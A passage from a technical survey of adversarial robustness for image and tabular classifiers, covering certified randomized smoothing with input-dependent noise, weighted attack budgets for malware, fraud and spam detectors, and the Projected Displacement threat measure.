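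The argument also works for noise means, so it applies to the one-dimensional example. At the input 0.1, smoothing the choice between the means 10 and −10 with a noise level of 1 gives R_σ = 0.1, and the certificate for the label has R_c = 10.1. The smaller radius, 0.1, is exactly the distance at which the deployed system changes its answer.

According to the paper, its method avoids the limit that Súkeník and colleagues found because its proof is based on how fast the vote can change. But requiring constant noise throughout the region is enough to avoid the limit, because Cohen's original proof then works just as well.

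The percentages below are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies of the image used for each certificate. All the classifiers first remove noise from the image with a diffusion model. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that selects, from several noise levels, the largest at which it can certify the input.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
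| Fixed at 0.25 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 73.5 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 55.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 54.8 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |

The fine-tuned dual method beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except 0. But a fixed noise level of 0.5, without fine-tuning, beats the dual method up to a radius of 1. The dual method's main advantage is that the same system can also certify some images at a radius of 2, where a fixed level of 0.5 certifies none. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, certified accuracy is 52% with noise fixed at 0.5, 48% with the dual method and 41% with Multiscale. At a radius of 2, the figures are 0%, 17% and 25%.

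ANCER beat fixed noise at almost every radius, but its certificates relied on stored regions, which give a weaker guarantee. Some of its advantage may come from that weaker guarantee, although the networks are too different for a direct comparison.

Certifying an image takes 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing. Preparing the training data takes much more computation. For ImageNet, finding the best noise level for each training image took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

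Extending the method to ellipsoids would be difficult. Adding a fourth noise level, 0.75, lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 41% to 35%, probably because the best level became harder to predict and to certify. ANCER chooses a continuous level for each of 3,072 pixels, so even nearly identical images are unlikely to get exactly the same noise. A dual version would have to select from a few prepared noise shapes. Its certified region would also be limited to the part of the ellipsoid within R_σ, which could cut off the long axes.

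### UCAN's three ways of choosing noise

Hong and colleagues (2025) give three ways to set the noise for each pixel in their method, UCAN ("Universally Certifies adversarial robustness with Anisotropic Noise").

Two of them are sound without repair because the noise does not depend on the input. One is the preset pattern with more noise towards the edges, and the other is the learned noise that all images share, which has a mean and a level for each pixel.

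The third generates new noise for each image. One small convolutional network takes the image and produces a mean for every pixel. A second takes the image with those means added and produces the noise levels. Both train together with the classifier. The training loss rewards correct answers and either a high average noise level, to enlarge the certified volume, or a high minimum level, to enlarge the certified radius. Generating the noise increases the time per ImageNet image only slightly, from 27.1 seconds with fixed noise to 27.4.

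The reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, are far above those of all 15 earlier methods in the comparison once the radius is large:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, fixed noise | 83 | 43 | 22 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues, noise level per image | 84 | 61 | 45 | 36 | 27 | 23 |
| UCAN, noise per image | 85 | 81 | 77 | 73 | 68 | 65 |

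The paper's headline improvement of 182.6% comes from its result of 65% at a radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method, which also relies on stored regions. On MNIST at the same radius, UCAN reports 97%, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. UCAN's two sound variants increase the certified radius only slightly, so nearly all of this improvement comes from choosing the noise separately for each image.

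UCAN also reports 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. This is essentially its ℓ₂ certificate restated in another norm, since a cube with that half-width just fits inside an ℓ₂ ball of radius 1.74. Hou and Liu's adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified only 43% of images correctly under PGD with the same budget. UCAN's ResNet-110 has more layers, but certified accuracy is supposed to be a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so a lead this large is a reason to check the certificate closely.

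### The argument that noise from the clean input is sound

Hong and colleagues correctly explain that noise generated from x + δ may follow a different distribution from noise generated from x, and that ANCER and RANCER need an extra component to keep their guarantees valid. To solve this, they generate the noise from the clean input and reuse it for every perturbed version during certification. They conclude that UCAN needs no stored regions.

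Their theorem covers any network and any noise means and levels that depend only on x. It states that the label does not change for any δ inside the ellipsoid if the noise at x + δ is still the noise chosen for x. In the notation above, this is a statement about g(x + δ; x), and it is true. (The printed proof leaves out a shift of the input, but the paper's general theorem includes it, and restoring it repairs the step.)

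The one-dimensional example meets every condition of this theorem, because the mean 10 · sign(x) depends only on x. For the input 0.1, the theorem guarantees that a classifier with the noise mean fixed at 10 gives a positive label under any change smaller than 10.1. The theorem is correct, but it does not apply to the deployed system, which switches to a mean of −10 at the input −0.1 and gives a negative label there.

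Like the deployed system in the example, UCAN's prediction algorithm generates the noise from the input it receives and counts the votes. It does not receive a separate clean copy, so under attack it generates the noise from x + δ and returns g(x + δ; x + δ).

Eiras and colleagues had already written that each classifier with noise fixed for one image is robust, but that the overall classifier, which chooses new noise for each input, may not be. UCAN certifies only the fixed-noise classifiers, so it doesn't need stored regions.

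For the guarantee to apply in practice, someone would have to generate the noise means and levels from the clean image before the attacker could alter it. The system would then have to receive these values through a channel the attacker can't tamper with, and use them on the possibly altered image. A trusted sender transmitting an image over an insecure connection could arrange this, for example, but a sender with the clean image and a secure channel could simply classify the image and send the label.

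### What the noise means can do

The means of the noise make the gap between the theorem and the deployed system especially serious. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) describes an earlier version of the approach and explains that a suitable mean can move an image from near the decision boundary towards the centre of its class. The means of 10 and −10 do this in the one-dimensional example. The means in UCAN are large, and Hong and colleagues report that these means compensate for the high noise levels.

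Small means can carry a lot of information when they cover thousands of pixels. Suppose the first network recognizes the class of a CIFAR-10 image and adds 0.1 to every pixel for one class and subtracts 0.1 for another. Each shift has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. With a noise level of 1, a classifier that used only this shift would be right on almost every noisy copy, and the certified radius would be large. But an attacker who fooled the first network with a small change to the image would reverse the shift, and the vote would change with it. The certified accuracy would then mostly reflect how well the first network classifies unaltered images.

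The published accuracies are what such a code would produce, though they do not prove that UCAN's networks learned one. UCAN's certified accuracy falls only from 85% at radius 0 to 65% at radius 2.25, and 85% is surprisingly high for noise levels close to 1. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, a large pretrained classifier with a diffusion model to remove the noise reached only 48% at a fixed noise level of 1.

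A direct test would attack the complete system, including the networks that generate the noise. If the attack changed the winning label within the certified radius more often than the small error rate that sampling allows, the certificates would not be valid guarantees for the deployed system.

Hong and Hong discuss a related attack that alters the input before certification so that the system certifies a wrong label. They report that their method resists this attack better than fixed noise. With fixed noise, however, the certificate of the clean image already limits the attack. If that image's label is correct and its certified radius is 1, no change smaller than 1 can lead to a certified wrong label, except through sampling error. Choosing the noise separately for each input removes that limit. In the one-dimensional example, a change of 0.2 produces a wrong label with a certified radius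 of 10.1.

Storing regions, as ANCER does, would keep UCAN's later answers consistent with its earlier ones. It would probably leave the 65% almost unchanged, because unaltered test images are rarely close enough to each other for their regions to conflict. An attacker who submitted the altered image first could still get a wrong label.

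## Attack budgets that differ between features, and training against them

In malware, spam, credit and fraud detection, the changes an attacker can make differ greatly from one feature to the next. An ellipsoid fitted to a network's decision boundary does not show which changes are possible.

### Why one budget doesn't suit tables and programs

Rescaling every column of a table to the same spread removes the differences in units, but it doesn't make a one-standard-deviation change in income as easy to fake as the same change in the hour of a loan application. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, add that the usual reason for small budgets, that changes should be imperceptible, has no clear meaning for tabular data. It is unclear, for example, whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible.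 A very noticeable change can also be profitable, as when a fraudster raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000 and still evades the detector.

Some features cannot change, and others depend on each other. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, use a network traffic dataset in which an attacker can alter 432 of the 756 features. In their phishing data, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it. A feature can also be easier to change in one direction than the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that it is easier to remove a signature from malware than to add one from Microsoft. A norm ball allows equal increases and decreases, so it cannot represent this difference.

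### Putting a matrix in front of the perturbation

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε,

where Ω is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. The identity matrix gives the ordinary ball. A diagonal matrix lets feature i change by up to ε/Ωᵢᵢ, and entries off the diagonal tilt the region. They choose Ω in four ways:

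- **Covariance.** The budget limits the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data, or only of the harmless class that the attacker wants to imitate.
- **Correlation with the label.** Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's absolute correlation with the label, so strongly correlated features get larger budgets.
- **Feature importance.** The same rule applies to Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features.
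- **Mask.** Only the features that an expert considers changeable get a budget.

Their German Credit data provide a two-feature example. The amount of a loan and its duration have a correlation of 0.62. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a change is

(δ₁² − 1.24δ₁δ₂ + δ₂²)/0.616.

With a budget of 1, the loan amount and duration can both rise by 0.90. If one rises while the other falls, each can change by only 0.44. Increasing the loan amount therefore uses more of the budget when the duration falls than when it rises by the same amount.

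For Gaussian data, Erdemir and colleagues show that limiting this distance excludes the least likely perturbations. The perturbed record may still be impossible, because the result applies only to the perturbation. A covariance matrix can discourage unusual combinations, but it cannot enforce an exact rule, such as that a hostname cannot be longer than the web address containing it.

The attack used in training is PGD with a different projection. Each step follows the ordinary gradient. If ‖Ωδ‖ then exceeds ε, the algorithm multiplies δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖, which shrinks the perturbation without changing its direction. This rescaling gives the nearest allowed point for a round ball, but usually not for an ellipsoid.

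Rescaling can weaken the attack. Consider a linear classifier with weights 4 and 1 and a score of 2, where Ω is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. At ε = 1, the worst allowed change is (−0.18, −0.71), which lowers the score by 1.41. PGD that starts from zero always steps along (−4, −1), and rescaling keeps it on that line, so it ends at (−0.25, −0.06) and lowers the score by only 1.06, however many steps it takes. An allowed change can flip the label once ε exceeds 1.41, but this attack flips it only above 1.89. Projecting onto the nearest allowed point would fix this.

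### What weighted training gained

Erdemir and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on four datasets: EMBER, which describes Windows programs with 2,381 features, and one each for PDF malware, credit risk and Twitter spam. They compared uniform and weighted training using perturbations of about the same average length. The table gives the percentage of attacked malicious or high-risk examples that each network still detected, with every method at its best training budget.

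| Data | Attack | Standard training | Uniform budget | Covariance of the harmless class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | Adding bytes to the program | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| PDF malware | Adding, removing and swapping objects | 11.1 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| Credit risk | Small changes weighted by feature correlation | 60.0 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Twitter spam | Changes guided by a simpler model of the classifier | 17.5 | 89.6 | 92.5 |

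The gaps between uniform and non-uniform training are often wider when both use the same budget. For example, with a training perturbation of length 0.3, the spam detector caught 58% of the attacks after uniform training and 68% after covariance training. But a defender can tune the budget, and then most of the improvement comes from adversarial training itself rather than from making the perturbations non-uniform.

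On Windows malware, the mask reached 95.8%, much better than any weighting computed from the data. The attacks added bytes to a file, which changes only three groups of features, and the mask confined training to those groups. This shows how much it helps to know what the attacker will do, but a defender rarely knows it so precisely.

The credit results are weak evidence because they rest on 155 attacked applications, and the networks classified at most 69.7% of unaltered applications correctly, while approving every application would be correct for 70% of the dataset. The malware test was also fairly easy because the attacker did not adapt to each defence. Erdemir and colleagues created the altered programs in advance, some of them to fool particular reference models.

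Weighted training also helped against uniform attacks, which is surprising because uniform training prepares a network for those attacks. Against PGD with a budget of 0.5, a spam detector trained with perturbations of average length 0.3 detected 31% of the attacks after uniform training and 62% after covariance training. Capping the length of every weighted perturbation reduced the latter figure to 48%. So a good part of the gain came from the extra length of some training perturbations, which exceeded the uniform limit, rather than from their direction.

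### Certificates for weighted budgets

Erdemir and colleagues adapted two kinds of certificate. One relaxes each ReLU to its smallest convex region and solves a linear program for the worst score. They changed only the input term, replacing the dual norm of a vector v with the dual norm of Ω⁻¹v. On 1,000 spam accounts, switching from a uniform region to a covariance region raised the certified share from 35% to 80% for the uniformly trained network and from 43% to 81% for the covariance-trained network.

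The paper interprets these figures as tighter certification, but a certificate for a smaller or easier region will succeed more often anyway. With correlation weights, the certified share was 77%. Because none of those weights exceeds 1 under the paper's formula, their region at the same ε would contain the whole uniform ball and should be harder to certify. The regions must therefore have had different scales, and the percentages cannot be compared without knowing them.

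The other certificate uses randomized smoothing with noise that has the same covariance as the data. The noise distribution is the same for every input, so the guarantee covers the deployed classifier. The theorem uses quantiles of the chi distribution (the distribution of the noise's length) where it should use those of the normal distribution. This mistake is safe because it always shrinks the certified region. With 31 features and 99% of the votes, the certified Mahalanobis radius is 1.72 instead of 2.33.

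### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues measure an attack by its total cost, which is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. Increasing a feature's value can cost more than decreasing it. For a dataset of card payments, they set the cost of changing the device at $0.10, the email address at $0.20 and the type of payment card at $20.

A cost-bounded attacker spends at most a fixed amount on each record. A utility-bounded attacker wants the gain minus the cost to be at least τ, so it will spend up to the gain minus τ. This makes valuable records the most exposed. In the payment data, the gain is the transaction amount.

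Their attack tries every possible change to a single feature, makes the one that raises the model's score most per dollar, and repeats this until the label flips or the budget runs out. Against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, it succeeded on almost every payment and earned an average of $125. This search is too slow for training, so they train with PGD on a weighted ℓ₁ ball that contains every change within the budget.

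They also compare each defence with deleting every feature the attacker can alter. For detecting Twitter bots, deletion lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence was pointless. Accuracy fell further for card payments, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for home loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%.

Chen and colleagues train decision trees, which security products use widely, to account for the cost of changing each feature. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and each rating sets a limit on how far the feature can move in that direction. These limits form a box around each example that can extend further up than down. A tree classifies by comparing features with thresholds. For each threshold it considers, the training algorithm finds the examples that could cross it within their limits and assigns them, one by one,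 to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the threshold that best separates the classes after these assignments.

The test used Twitter spam data with 25 features and a solver that finds the lowest-cost successful attack. The four cost functions, A to D, assign different relative values to the same ratings. For each function, the table shows the best-performing model trained for it.

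| Training | Accuracy (%) | False positives (%) | Attack cost A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.4 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Uniform budget of 0.03 | 96.6 | 5.5 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Uniform budget of 0.1 | 91.9 | 12.0 | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| Box for A | 96.5 | 4.1 | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| Box for B | 97.8 | 2.7 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
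| Box for C | 94.5 | 5.9 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Box for D | 96.5 | 4.8 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

In the paper's main result, the box for A makes attacks 10.6 times as expensive as standard training does. A uniform budget of 0.1 makes them 15.6 times as expensive, but it also flags 12% of harmless tweets. The main argument for unequal budgets is therefore better accuracy. The box for B beats the uniform budget of 0.03 in every column.

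The box for B raises attack costs by 13% to 30% over the smaller uniform budget, but the unequal budgets may account for little of this improvement, because the uniform models were trained with an earlier algorithm. On four other datasets, with uniform budgets throughout, the new algorithm alone increased the perturbation needed to fool boosted trees by an average of 25%.

### Attacks that must produce a valid record

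A weighted budget can still allow records that could not exist. TabularBench therefore counts an attack as successful only if the altered record satisfies the rules of its dataset. The benchmark covers credit scoring, phishing, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care, and includes more than 200 neural networks. Its attack combines a gradient search with a genetic algorithm that looks for small, valid changes.

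Networks with similar ordinary accuracy differed greatly in robust accuracy, which is their accuracy under attack. In phishing detection, all five architectures reached 92% to 95% ordinary accuracy with standard training, but their robust accuracy ranged from 9% to 58%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to between 56% and 92%. Without adversarial training, robustness to an attack that ignored the rules did not predict robustness to one that followed them.

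The benchmark still measures the size of a change with a uniform ℓ₂ norm. Simonetto and colleagues explain that nobody has tested the alternatives against human judgement or against each other. The benchmark's rules define which records are possible, but not how difficult each change would be to make.

The rules are also hard to standardize. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 systematic review, finds that some studies check only simple structural limits while others apply detailed domain rules. *FraudBench* (2026) examines how conclusions about financial models' robustness change with the test protocol.

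### Does training on impossible examples help?

Valid attacks take far longer to compute. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, report that generating a working piece of altered malware takes 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for a PGD example. They therefore tested whether a model trained on quickly computed but impossible examples also withstands realistic attacks.

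In botnet detection, PGD training raised robust accuracy against a realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% on three datasets to 100% on all of them, even though none of the PGD examples obeyed the rules of network traffic. The detectors lost hardly any performance on unperturbed traffic.

Training a malware detector on feature changes did not protect it against an attack that rewrites the program while preserving its malicious behaviour. In text classification, training on misspelled words gave partial protection against synonym replacement. On offensive tweets, it raised robust accuracy against that attack from 12% to 19%, compared with 43% after training on synonym replacement itself. Generating up to four times as many misspellings didn't close the gap.

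Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction and size of the perturbations. In the botnet data, perturbations that took little compute to generate pointed in nearly the same directions as realistic ones, with average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. In the malware data, the directions differed, and the perturbations that took little compute were much smaller than the realistic ones.

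Direction seems to matter more than distance for botnets, because PGD training gave full protection even on the two of three datasets where the realistic attack moved examples about four times as far as PGD did. But agreement in direction is not enough for full protection, since the cosine similarities for text were also about 0.9 and the protection was only partial. The realistic text examples were spread over a wider region than the misspellings covered.

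The malware result seems to contradict Erdemir and colleagues, whose feature-space training did help against altered programs. The results probably differ because the attacks did. Erdemir and colleagues' attacks came from a fixed collection of files and mostly added bytes in ways that shift a few groups of features, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for a sequence of modifications.

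The same contrast matters when interpreting TabularBench's results. Its malware detectors, which use data that Dyrmishi and colleagues prepared, have 93% to 97% robust accuracy after standard training, and adversarial training barely changes this. The benchmark's attack edits features within a small ℓ₂ budget, so the scores are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who rewrites the program.

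More recent work on malware focuses on attacks that modify the program itself. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that feature extraction cannot be reversed, so a successful change to the features may not correspond to any program. The most established Android attacks therefore transplant code from harmless apps, and the effect of that code on the features is known in advance. The paper still describes adversarial training as one of the few defences with consistent empirical support.

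Another approach allows an unlimited budget for increases in a feature and none for decreases. It uses a detector whose score can never fall when a feature increases, so an attacker cannot escape detection by adding harmless content, however much they add. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that an earlier detector of this kind was robust but had a significant loss in detection.

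### When the defender guesses the weights wrongly

The main objection to unequal budgets is that they protect the wrong features if the defender misjudges the attacker. The linear classifier with weights 4 and 1 and a score of 2 is safe for changes of up to 0.25 in feature 1 and 1 in feature 2. If the attacker's real limits are the other way round, lowering feature 1 by slightly more than 0.5 flips the label. Training can make the mistake worse because it leads the model to rely on features the defender believes are hard to change.

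Kireev and colleagues tested models trained against the wrong attacker. When they trained a model against a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker made a large profit. They also trained models against a fixed budget and tested them against a profit-seeking attacker, who spends in proportion to the gain. On home loans, this training helped little, and in one setting it increased the attacker's profit. Training against the profit-seeking attacker also improved robustness to fixed budgets, and they recommend it when the attacker's aim is unknown.

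Chen's results suggest that moderate errors in the assumed feature costs matter little. The box for C did at least as well as the box for each other cost function, even when the attacker's costs followed that other function. But all four functions use the same expert ratings, so no attacker in this test can easily change a feature that the defender assumes is hard to change. Kireev and colleagues also gave the attacker and the defender the same costs.

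In Erdemir's credit experiment, the attack and the training come closer to ranking the features in opposite orders, apparently by accident. According to Kireev and colleagues, the attack makes larger changes to features with a low correlation to the label, and correlation-weighted training gives those features the smallest budgets. Networks trained this way still detected slightly more attacks than uniformly trained ones at every budget, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. However, the experiment used so few applications and such inaccurate networks that this is only weak evidence that the mismatch is harmless.

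Kireev and colleagues argue that the defender needs only lower bounds on prices, because a model that withstands every attack affordable at those prices also withstands an attacker who has to pay more. This holds if the model really is robust throughout the larger region that the lower prices allow. In Chen's experiments, however, training with larger boxes generally lowered accuracy and raised false positives, and did not reliably make attacks more expensive. Among the boxes for A, the largest had limits nearly three times as wide as the best one, but the cheapest attack on the model trained with it cost only a third as much.

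## Measuring how dangerous an image change is by its direction

An expert can estimate how hard it is to change a column in a table, but not a single pixel in a photograph, which has no meaning of its own. A change to a photograph should be judged by whether people still see the same thing in it. A norm ball can include changes that alter what people see and exclude changes that don't.

A large change to an image can be harmless. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) compressed a photograph of a lionfish as a JPEG file, which changed at least one pixel value by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 16 times the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the fish is still easy to recognize. Small changes can also alter the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*,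 Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of only 19 from the original, although random noise of the same length is invisible.

### Changes that people notice and the model ignores

An ordinary attack changes the model's answer while the true class stays the same. An image change can also alter the true class without affecting the model's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) attributes this second kind of error to excessive invariance, meaning that the model ignores features that matter for the task.

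They demonstrated it with an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network classified ImageNet about as well as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared to 30.4%. A gradient search achieved nearly the same effect on a ResNet-152.

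The usual training loss does not reward a network for using more features than it needs to predict the labels. To show this, the same team added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed the class. A ResNet made no training errors but misclassified 74% of the test digits, which lacked the extra pixel. An invertible network misclassified 57%, and training it with a loss that penalizes class information in the ignored numbers reduced this to 35%.

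Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label. No perturbation can change its answer, so it misses every change of class. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most small changes have no effect on it, but this first step can make an image that people read as a 4 identical to a 1.

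To measure the problem within a norm ball, Tramèr and colleagues searched the MNIST training set for digits of other classes. They shifted and rotated these slightly, picked the one closest to the original digit, and moved the original towards it within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks on which each model agreed with the new human label. (For these columns, the most common human answer only had to change.)

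| Allowed change | Attacks that changed the human label (%) | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 (%) | Binary-ABS, a robust model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, 26 on average | 55 | 80 | 56 | 47 |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37 | 51 | 16 | 8 |

Each attack started from 100 digits, so the percentages for the models are based on a few dozen images at most. But the ordinary network agreed with people most often in every row, and networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often. Even training with budgets below 0.1 made a network worse on these images than no adversarial training. At a budget of 0.4, editing digits by hand changed the human label 88% of the time, much more often than the automated search did.

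### When a large certified region is a fault

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. As expected from the certificates, it kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automated examples at that budget. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those examples (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the 50 digits edited by hand.

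The proofs are correct, but the ball includes images in which the digit has become a different one. A certificate that covers such an image proves that the model misclassifies it. A larger certified region, whether a ball, box or ellipsoid, is therefore better only up to the true class boundary. A region that gains volume by extending far along pixels the model ignores may contain images of another class drawn with those pixels.

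Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST digits are centred and clean, so ambiguous digits hardly occur. A model can rely on crude features that happen to predict the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard to change within a budget of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small shifts and rotations to adversarial training brought models closer to the human labels, but with large budgets these models still did worse than an undefended network.

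An ideal distance measure would place every image of the original's class closer to it than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because a program could then label any new image correctly by finding the closest of a set of labelled examples, one per class. Any practical measure of danger therefore has to approximate a classifier and will have that classifier's errors.

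### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues measure the danger of a change by how far it moves an image towards examples of other classes. Their measure, Projected Displacement (PD), gives each change δ to an input x a number called its threat:

1. Choose k training examples from every class other than the correct class of x.
2. For each chosen example z, find the distance D from x to z and the unit vector u that points from x to z. This is an unsafe direction, because moving far enough along it changes the true class.
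3. Project δ onto u by computing δ·u, and replace negative values with zero.
4. Divide by D/2, since the true class must change somewhere before z and halfway is a reasonable guess.
5. Take the largest result over all the chosen examples.

In a formula,

threat(x, δ) = max over z of max(δ·u, 0) / (D/2).

As a two-dimensional example, put the input at (0, 0) and let the chosen examples of other classes be at (2, 0) and (−3, 4). Their distances are 2 and 5, and the unsafe directions are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The threat of a change (δ₁, δ₂) is the largest of δ₁/1, (−0.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂)/2.5 and zero. Five changes of length 2 give very different results:

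| Change | Towards the first example | Towards the second example | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1, the permitted changes are those with δ₁ ≤ 1 and −0.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ ≤ 2.5. Each example adds one flat boundary, and the permitted set is the region inside all of them, which can be unbounded. Here a change of (0, −100) has no threat, because neither example lies in that direction. For images, the range of possible pixel values still limits the change.

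At a threshold of 1, a change reaches a flat limit exactly when the altered input is equally far from the original and from the example z. The permitted set therefore contains the altered images that are at least as close to the original, in ordinary ℓ2 distance, as to any of the chosen examples. This makes PD at this threshold a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares pixels.

Existing attacks are easy to adapt to PD. Scaling a change scales its threat by the same factor, so halving a change with threat 2 brings its threat down to 1. As with rescaling for ellipsoids, the result may not be the nearest permitted change. In the example, (2, 1) shrinks to (1, 0.5), but (1, 1) is also permitted and is closer to (2, 1). Muthukumar and colleagues also give a slower method, which repeatedly projects the change onto the flat limit it exceeds most. In general, such a procedure finds a permitted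 change but not necessarily the nearest one, although they call it exact.

### The theory behind the measure

PD approximates an ideal version that uses the true class boundary instead of examples. For every direction in which the true class eventually changes, the ideal version divides the projection by the distance at which the class first changes. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every image change that alters the true class has an ideal threat above 1. A perfect classifier would therefore pass a robustness test at that threshold, but it would fail a test that uses a norm ball containing the pineapple.

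The guarantee works in one direction only, because harmless changes can also have a threat above 1. Suppose the true boundary is flat, at distance r along the unit vector n. Taking the maximum over all unsafe directions gives an ideal threat of

(‖δ‖ + δ·n) / (2r).

A change of length 3r parallel to the boundary can never alter the class. It still has a threat of 1.5, because the direction halfway between this change and n is unsafe and the change has a large component along it.

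The practical version uses far fewer directions. This loses the guarantee but allows more harmless changes. Random noise on an ImageNet photograph, for example, is almost at right angles to any fixed direction, so it moves the image only a little towards each chosen example.

### Adding information about the task

Users can adapt PD to the parts of an image or the kinds of mistake that matter to them. One variant, PD-S, counts only the pixels inside a mask that marks the object. In one photograph, a change to the background had a threat of 1.4 under PD and 0 under PD-S, while a change to the object had 0.68 and 1.78. (According to the printed formula, the last two numbers should be equal, since all of that change lies inside the mask. The implementation probably also measures D within the mask.)

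Another variant, PD-W, multiplies D by a weight between 0 and 1 that is smaller for more similar classes. This increases the threat of moving towards a similar class, so the permitted set contains fewer such changes. A classifier that confuses two breeds of hound then loses less of its robust accuracy than one that confuses a hound with a fire truck. The weight comes from the average pixel distance between the classes, their distance in the WordNet hierarchy of concepts, and a learned perceptual distance. As printed, the weight can be zero for the most similar class, which would make the threat infinite, so an implementation needs a lower limit.

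### Separating safe from unsafe changes on ImageNet

Muthukumar and colleagues compared PD with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and DreamSim, a perceptual distance based on neural networks. For safe changes, they applied 30 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For unsafe changes, they used the difference between two validation images of different classes, which turns one image into the other when added to it.

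They used 50 examples per class, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions for each image. For each class, they started with a random example and repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen. In their tests, 20 examples per class were enough to give class-changing differences a threat above 1, and 50 was the most their hardware could handle. The chosen images contain about 7.5 billion pixel values, or 30 gigabytes at four bytes each.

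The table gives the average threat of the safe changes. Muthukumar and colleagues set the thresholds at about half the average for unsafe changes, so the unsafe averages are roughly 2 for PD and 0.5 for DreamSim.

| Safe change | PD, weakest | PD, strongest | DreamSim, weakest | DreamSim, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
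| Noise | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
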